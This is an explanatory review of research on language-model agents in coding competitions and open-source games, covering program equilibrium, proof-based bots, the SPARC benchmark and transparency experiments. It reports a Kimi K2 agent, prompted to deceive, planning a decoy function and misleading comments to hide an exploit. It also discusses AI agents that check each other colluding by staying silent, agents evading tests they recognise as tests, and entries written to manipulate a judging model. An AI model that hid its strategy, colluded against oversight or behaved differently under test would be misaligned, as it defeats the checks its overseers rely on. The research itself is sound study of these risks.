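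In some arenas, the logs may have contained too little information about the opponent. RoboCode's logs contain only totals such as survival points and damage dealt, so an agent can't learn from them how its rival moves or aims. To find out, it would have to build a test into its own program and, in CodeClash, also have that program record what happened.

Yang and colleagues tested whether better tools would help by giving three models a richer set, including a file viewer and a way to search the structure of code. The models' places on the human ladder moved by at most two ranks. More than 85% of the agents' commands ran successfully, so command errors were not the obstacle either. The experiment doesn't rule out poor analysis tools as a cause, because the added tools were for navigating code. The agents had no ready-made program for analysing matches, such as one that lists the rival's most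 common move in each situation.

Agents may also study the logs, reach a wrong diagnosis and never check it. CodeClash measured how often this happened, but had no condition that forced agents to test their changes. *Code-Space Response Oracles* built testing into the process. Revision raised the combined score from −54 to 122 when the prompt contained source code, but made almost no difference when it contained summaries. Tests also need enough games, because an agent that tries a change in only a few can easily keep a bad edit or discard a good one. In capture the flag, Li and colleagues found almost no relation (a rank correlation of 0.11) between a program's score over three games against each opponent and its score over 20 to 40 games.

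The last possibility is that studying a rival helps less than improving the program in general. The ratings partly support this. o3 had the least evidence for its edits and seldom tested them, yet its overall rating was 120 points higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4, which had evidence for most of its edits. That gap corresponds to winning about two-thirds of tournaments. However, the two models differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested whether an hour spent countering a rival helps more than an hour of general improvement.

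A counter-strategy may also be out of date before its first game. Both agents in CodeClash edit their code at the same time, so each log records a program that the rival may already be replacing. A program that takes its rival's current code as input doesn't have this delay.

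## Games in which both sides can read each other's strategy

When Shadarevian and colleagues showed an agent its opponent's program, the opponent could not read the agent's strategy. The opponent's program was already fixed, so the agent only had to find the best response to it. If both players can read each other's strategy, each strategy can depend on the other's text, so a player's choice of text can also affect how the other side moves.

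Being readable can hurt a player or help it. Suppose a player in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma publishes the rule "always cooperate". A reader can defect and earn 5 instead of 3, leaving the player with 0. If the player instead publishes a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate back, the same reader does better by cooperating. An ordinary promise to do this is hard to believe because the player can break it when it moves. A published program makes the move itself, so the promise is credible as long as the player can't swap the program afterwards.

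### Program equilibrium

In an open-source game, each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code and returns a move. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs that form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, illustrate the idea with Tennenholtz's CliqueBot. This program cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In a single round with the usual payoffs, a player facing CliqueBot has these options:

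| Program the player submits | Its move | CliqueBot's move | Player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of CliqueBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 |
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | 0 |
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | 1 |

Two copies of CliqueBot are in equilibrium because CliqueBot defects against any program that isn't an exact copy of itself, which leaves that program with at most 1 point. In the ordinary game, a player who switches from cooperating to defecting gains 2 points because the opponent's move stays the same, but here the switch makes the opponent defect too.

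Mutual defection is also still an equilibrium, because no program can earn more than 1 against a program that always defects. Being able to read each other therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

### Repairing the exact-copy rule

CliqueBot is fragile because it compares the programs' text rather than their behaviour. If one player renames a variable or adds a blank line, both programs defect and each player earns 1 instead of 3. Two players who want to cooperate must therefore agree on the exact code in advance.

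One fix is to accept programs that are similar rather than identical. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that judge similarity by searching the opponent's code for keywords and patterns. In each of ten runs, two separately written programs played a 20-round prisoner's dilemma. They cooperated in 85.5% of moves, and in 305 of the 306 moves that followed mutual cooperation. But the prompt also suggested starting cooperatively and falling back on a rule such as tit-for-tat, which could produce the same result without comparing code. Every opponent was a program of the same kind, so the test doesn't show whether these programs would detect a defector.

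A program can also run its opponent's code to see what it would do, but two programs that simulate each other can loop forever. Caspar Oesterheld's solution, published in 2019, is a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. If that probability is 5%, a chain of two such programs simulating each other ends after about 20 steps on average. A program that always defects earns an average of only 1.2 against this program, so cooperating is better.

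Another way to avoid the loop is to simulate the opponent against a third program. TitForTatBot, one of the programs that Duclaux and colleagues study, cooperates if its opponent would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. This check always finishes if the opponent's own check does, but it tests how the opponent treats a different player. A program called OBot exploits this by cooperating only with programs that cooperate with everyone, including defectors. It therefore passes TitForTatBot's check and then defects against TitForTatBot.

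Proof-based programs reason about the opponent's code without running it. DupocBot, whose name stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches for a mathematical proof, up to a maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no opponent can exploit it.

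DupocBot cooperates with a copy of itself only if it finds a proof that the copy cooperates, and the copy follows the same rule, which looks circular. A result in logic called Löb's theorem resolves the problem. If a system can prove that "a proof of $X$ would make $X$ true", then it can prove $X$. Here $X$ is the statement that DupocBot cooperates with its copy. A short enough proof of $X$ would make $X$ true, because DupocBot would find the proof and cooperate, and the system can prove this from the code. Using a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies do cooperate if the limit is high enough. The pair is also a program equilibrium. Unlike CliqueBot, DupocBot cooperates with some programs whose code is nothing like its own.

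DupocBot is safe, but it isn't always a best response. Against a program that always cooperates, it also cooperates, and so scores 2 points fewer than it would by defecting.

A bot's default move when it finds no proof matters a great deal. CupodBot is the mirror image of DupocBot, since it cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Duclaux and colleagues proved that DupocBot exploits CupodBot, settling an open question. In the proof system they use, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns DupocBot into CupodBot, so the two must make opposite moves when they meet. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

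These programs are theoretical because their search for a proof, though finite, is far too long to carry out. Duclaux and colleagues instead prove how each pair would play and check the proofs with a program called Lean. Agents need a quicker way to read an opponent's code if they are to use it in practice.

### Predicting a program's moves from its code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used a benchmark called SPARC to test whether language models can predict a strategy's behavior from its code. SPARC contains 239 human-written Python strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A model reads one strategy's code and answers yes or no to whether that strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

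To check that models weren't just recognising names such as "TitForTat", the researchers removed comments and meaningful class names in one version of the code and replaced every name with a random string in another. The table gives the share of correct answers for four of the twelve models.

| Model | Original code | Class names replaced | All names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
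| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning first | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning first | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning first | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The best models lost only a few points when all the names were removed, so they were following the logic of the code. Weaker models did much better when they reasoned in writing. Without reasoning, Mistral Small did worse than it would have by always giving the more common answer, which would score at least 50%.

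Models made more mistakes with the 85 strategies that involve chance. Some of these mistakes may not be reading errors, because the correct answer came from running the program, and a strategy that defects at random may happen to cooperate for ten rounds.

SPARC also doesn't test whether a model knows if its opponent would punish a defection, which is what an agent most needs to know before trying to exploit that opponent. The correct answer is "yes" for "always cooperate", tit-for-tat and grim trigger, so a model could get a perfect score without being able to tell them apart.

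### What models write when their opponent can read it

In their main experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of Kimi K2, an openly available model, write programs that played against each other. Each match had ten meetings, and in each meeting the programs played a game of several moves. Before each meeting, each copy saw its opponent's previous program and the results so far, described a plan in ordinary language and turned it into code. Its program then received the opponent's current code as input. The model could therefore respond to the opponent's previous program by writing a new one, which could then respond to the opponent's current program during play.

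The two games were the ten-round prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a small grid and collect coins. A player gains 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Players cooperate by collecting only coins of their own colour.

The researchers gave the agents one of three goals. Payoff maximisers only had to score as much as possible. Cooperative agents had to do so without deceiving or harming the opponent, though they could defend themselves. Deceptive agents could mislead the opponent, and the researchers reminded them in the prompt that the opponent would see their code. Each pairing played ten matches.

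GPT-4o then compared each new program and plan with the opponent's previous ones. It classed most of the cooperative agents' changes as countermeasures, meaning defences against something in the opponent's program. These agents also copied their opponent's logic more than the others did. Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents the most and were the only ones to use feints often. Payoff maximisers mixed defence with exploitation.

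From the second meeting on, GPT-4o found a clear link to the opponent's previous program in all but 9.9% of cases. The prompt told the agents to begin by analysing the opponent's code, which weakens this as evidence that they used what they read. GPT-4o also saw the agents' stated plans, so its labels partly reflect what the agents intended. An attempt at exploitation counted even if it earned nothing.

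The effects on payoffs were more modest. All three types of agent generally did best against cooperative agents, which lost a few points to the other two types. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. In the Coin Game, the payoff maximisers did best.

### How the programs changed over ten meetings

The programs themselves analysed the opponent's code most in the first meeting, when the model had no earlier program to study. This became much less common in later meetings. The agents still responded to each other, but the model did more of the code reading between meetings, and the programs relied more on the history of play.

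In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs also became simpler as the agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, they became more complex until the last meeting, because a good program for that game has to track positions and predict movements.

Because the agents moved to tit-for-tat, it is hard to attribute their cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma to seeing each other's code. Tit-for-tat uses only past moves, so agents could have reached it without seeing any code, and the experiment had no condition in which the code was hidden. A single-round game would be a better test, because it has no past moves and a program can make its cooperation depend on its opponent only by reading the opponent's code.

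### An agent that found a weakness in its opponent's code

One match in the Coin Game shows how an agent can use what it reads. In the ninth meeting, a deceptive agent read the program of a payoff maximiser. It noted that the program followed a fixed greedy rule with no randomness and ignored both the history and its opponent's actual logic, so the agent could predict the program's next move.

The agent planned a program that would try each of its possible moves, work out the opponent's reply and choose the move that gave it the largest lead. To disguise this, it planned to add an unused function that looked like a simple greedy rule and comments that described the program as a slightly improved version of that rule.

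The program Kimi K2 then wrote includes the look-ahead but leaves out the decoy function and the comments, so an opponent could easily have seen how it worked. It also appears to contain a mistake. The plan correctly states that the opponent normally heads for the red coin, but the code gives the two coins to the prediction function in the wrong order, so it usually predicts that the opponent will head for the blue one. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner give no score for this match, so the case shows that Kimi K2 could find a weakness by reading code and design a way to exploit it, but not that the exploit worked.

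### Which agents survive in a population

To see which goals would do best in the long run, the researchers imagined a large population made up of the three types. A type becomes more common if it earns more than the population average and less common if it earns less. If $x_i$ is the share of type $i$ and $A$ is the table of average payoffs between types, the share changes at the rate

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\left[(A\mathbf{x})_i - \mathbf{x}^{T}A\mathbf{x}\right],$$

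where $(A\mathbf{x})_i$ is the average payoff of type $i$ and $\mathbf{x}^{T}A\mathbf{x}$ is the average for everyone. Biologists and economists call this replicator dynamics.

In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers took over from any mixed starting point. In the prisoner's dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix. Cooperative agents can therefore resist being displaced by agents told to deceive them, at least in a game with a simple, well-known defence.

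Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call these outcomes approximate program equilibria. The term is generous, because the calculation compares only three types of agent. In a true program equilibrium, no player can gain by switching to any other program, including programs that Kimi K2 did not write.

### Partial transparency

Players often know something about each other's strategy without being able to read all of it. A company might be able to send test questions to a rival's agent, for example, or know which model it runs on. Duclaux and colleagues modelled such situations in November 2026. Their players are formal programs like DupocBot, not language models.

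In this model, a program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to each program on a fixed list. With full transparency, the opponent's actual program gets a probability of 1. With no transparency, the belief is the same whichever program the opponent has submitted.

Each program then adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold called its caution. Suppose DupocBot assigns a probability of 0.6 to TitForTatBot, 0.25 to another DupocBot and 0.15 to a program that always defects. It would cooperate with the first two, which total 0.85, so it cooperates if its caution is 0.8 and defects if it is 0.9. With a caution of 0.8, DupocBot is no longer safe from exploitation, because its opponent may be the program that always defects.

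Information about an opponent helps only if it reveals how the opponent will act. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the only stable outcomes in fixed programs are those of the ordinary game if both players can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the other side but makes any move they like. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. For the same reason, tests of an agent's behaviour can fail if the agent can tell a test from the real interaction.

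### More transparency and more cooperation

The main experiment used a single-round prisoner's dilemma and eight programs. Two always play a fixed move, four simulate their opponent, and two search for proofs. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets −1.

With full transparency, the researchers found equilibria in which both sides always cooperate, both always defect, or both cooperate 11/18 of the time. When they simulated populations of the eight programs under replicator dynamics, every random starting mix ended in full cooperation. Sometimes only DupocBot survived, but usually it shared the population with TitForTatBot and the program that always cooperates.

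The next experiments varied transparency from 0 to 1, measured as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes. Some beliefs were based on how similarly two programs behave, and others on how similar their code is.

Full cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. At a caution of 0.8, with beliefs based on behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. At a caution of 0.5, full cooperation required a transparency of only 0.14 with beliefs based on behaviour and 0.07 with beliefs based on code. At a caution of 1, programs cooperated only under full transparency. The sudden change is partly a product of the model, since each program's own rule is a sharp threshold. Below the required level, populations settled on mutual defection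 except in three narrow ranges, where cooperation rose and fell in cycles.

The finding comes from a small, hand-picked list of programs, and Duclaux and colleagues have not proved that more transparency always helps. It also depends on an unsolved problem in logic. In two pairings, DupocBot's move depends on whether it can find a short enough proof that another search will fail, and nobody knows if such a proof exists. The main results assume that it doesn't. If it does, 95.9% of populations, rather than all of them, reach full cooperation under full transparency. High transparency still leads to full cooperation, but full cooperation no longer begins at a single level of transparency.

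Duclaux and colleagues also call this cooperation collusion, because what benefits the players may harm the people who rely on them. Suppose a company uses two AI agents to check each other's work. Each is tempted to report the other's faults, although both do better if neither reports. The agents cooperate by staying silent, which defeats the purpose of the checks. Letting them read each other's strategies could make this silence easier to sustain. The researchers expect frontier language models to behave similarly but have not tested any.

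### Strategies written in plain language

Strategies that both sides can read can be written in ordinary language instead of code, as in the Open Strategy Dictator Game, launched in November 2025. One player, the dictator, divides 60 units between itself and a recipient. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads both strategies and works out the split that the dictator's rule implies. Each strategy plays both roles, so how it treats others as dictator can affect what it receives as recipient.

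The organiser has published the rounds of a small example tournament. One strategy, "friend-to-all", always splits the money equally. Another, "hard-line", gives nothing to selfish strategies or to those that share with everyone. In *Round 6*, hard-line kept all 60 units when friend-to-all was the recipient. When the roles were reversed in *Round 26*, friend-to-all still gave it 30, so hard-line took 90 of the 120 units across the two rounds. Two other strategies gave friend-to-all nothing in *Round 18* and *Round 31*, while "anti-exploiter" split equally with it in *Round 33*.

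Four strategies in the tournament shared only under certain conditions, and they did much better with each other. All eleven published rounds between two different ones ended in an equal split. For example, hard-line split the money equally with "conditional-cooperator" in *Round 3*, and conditional-cooperator did the same with hard-line in *Round 1*. Hard-line and anti-exploiter both gave nothing to "tiger", a strategy that always keeps everything, in *Round 15* and *Round 4*.

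Hard-line and conditional-cooperator have quite different wording, so an exact-copy rule would have kept them from cooperating. A language model can recognise that two texts express similar conditions, but its judgement may be debatable. In *Round 13*, the model judged a strategy called "intelligence" to be "kind, cooperative or generous". That strategy shares with recipients whose rules are hard to write as a simple program and takes everything from the rest, so another reader might have disagreed. A participant could also write a text designed to manipulate the model, so the organiser reviews entries and rejects obvious attempts.

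These rounds show how written rules interact when a model applies them. The prompt told the model to follow the dictator's strategy, and the hard-line rule already included the punishment, so the rounds are not evidence that a model would choose to exploit a generous opponent.

### Why fixed rules lose and conditional rules cooperate

Friend-to-all is vulnerable because it responds the same way whatever the other player writes. An opponent that reads its strategy can keep all 60 units and still receive half when the roles are reversed. Against conditional-cooperator, a strategy that keeps all 60 units gets nothing when the roles are reversed. Its total is still 60 units, the same as from two equal splits, but each extra unit a player gets in a game adds less to the score than the one before, so the equal splits score higher.

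The prisoner's dilemma shows how accurately a conditional player has to read. Suppose it recognises a defector with probability $d$ and wrongly treats a cooperator as a defector with probability $m$. With the usual payoffs, a player facing it earns on average

$$5(1-d) + 1d = 5 - 4d$$

by defecting and $3(1-m)$ by cooperating. Against "always cooperate", both $d$ and $m$ are 0, so defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the conditional player never misjudges a cooperator, cooperating becomes the better choice once $d$ exceeds 0.5.

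If it misreads both kinds of program 12% of the time, roughly the error rate of the best model on SPARC, defecting earns 1.48 and cooperating earns 2.64. Cooperating can therefore remain the better choice even with a fair number of reading errors. But the programs in SPARC were not written to mislead anyone. An opponent that knows how the other side reads can try to write code that looks cooperative but defects. If this works, it lowers $d$ and makes defecting more attractive.
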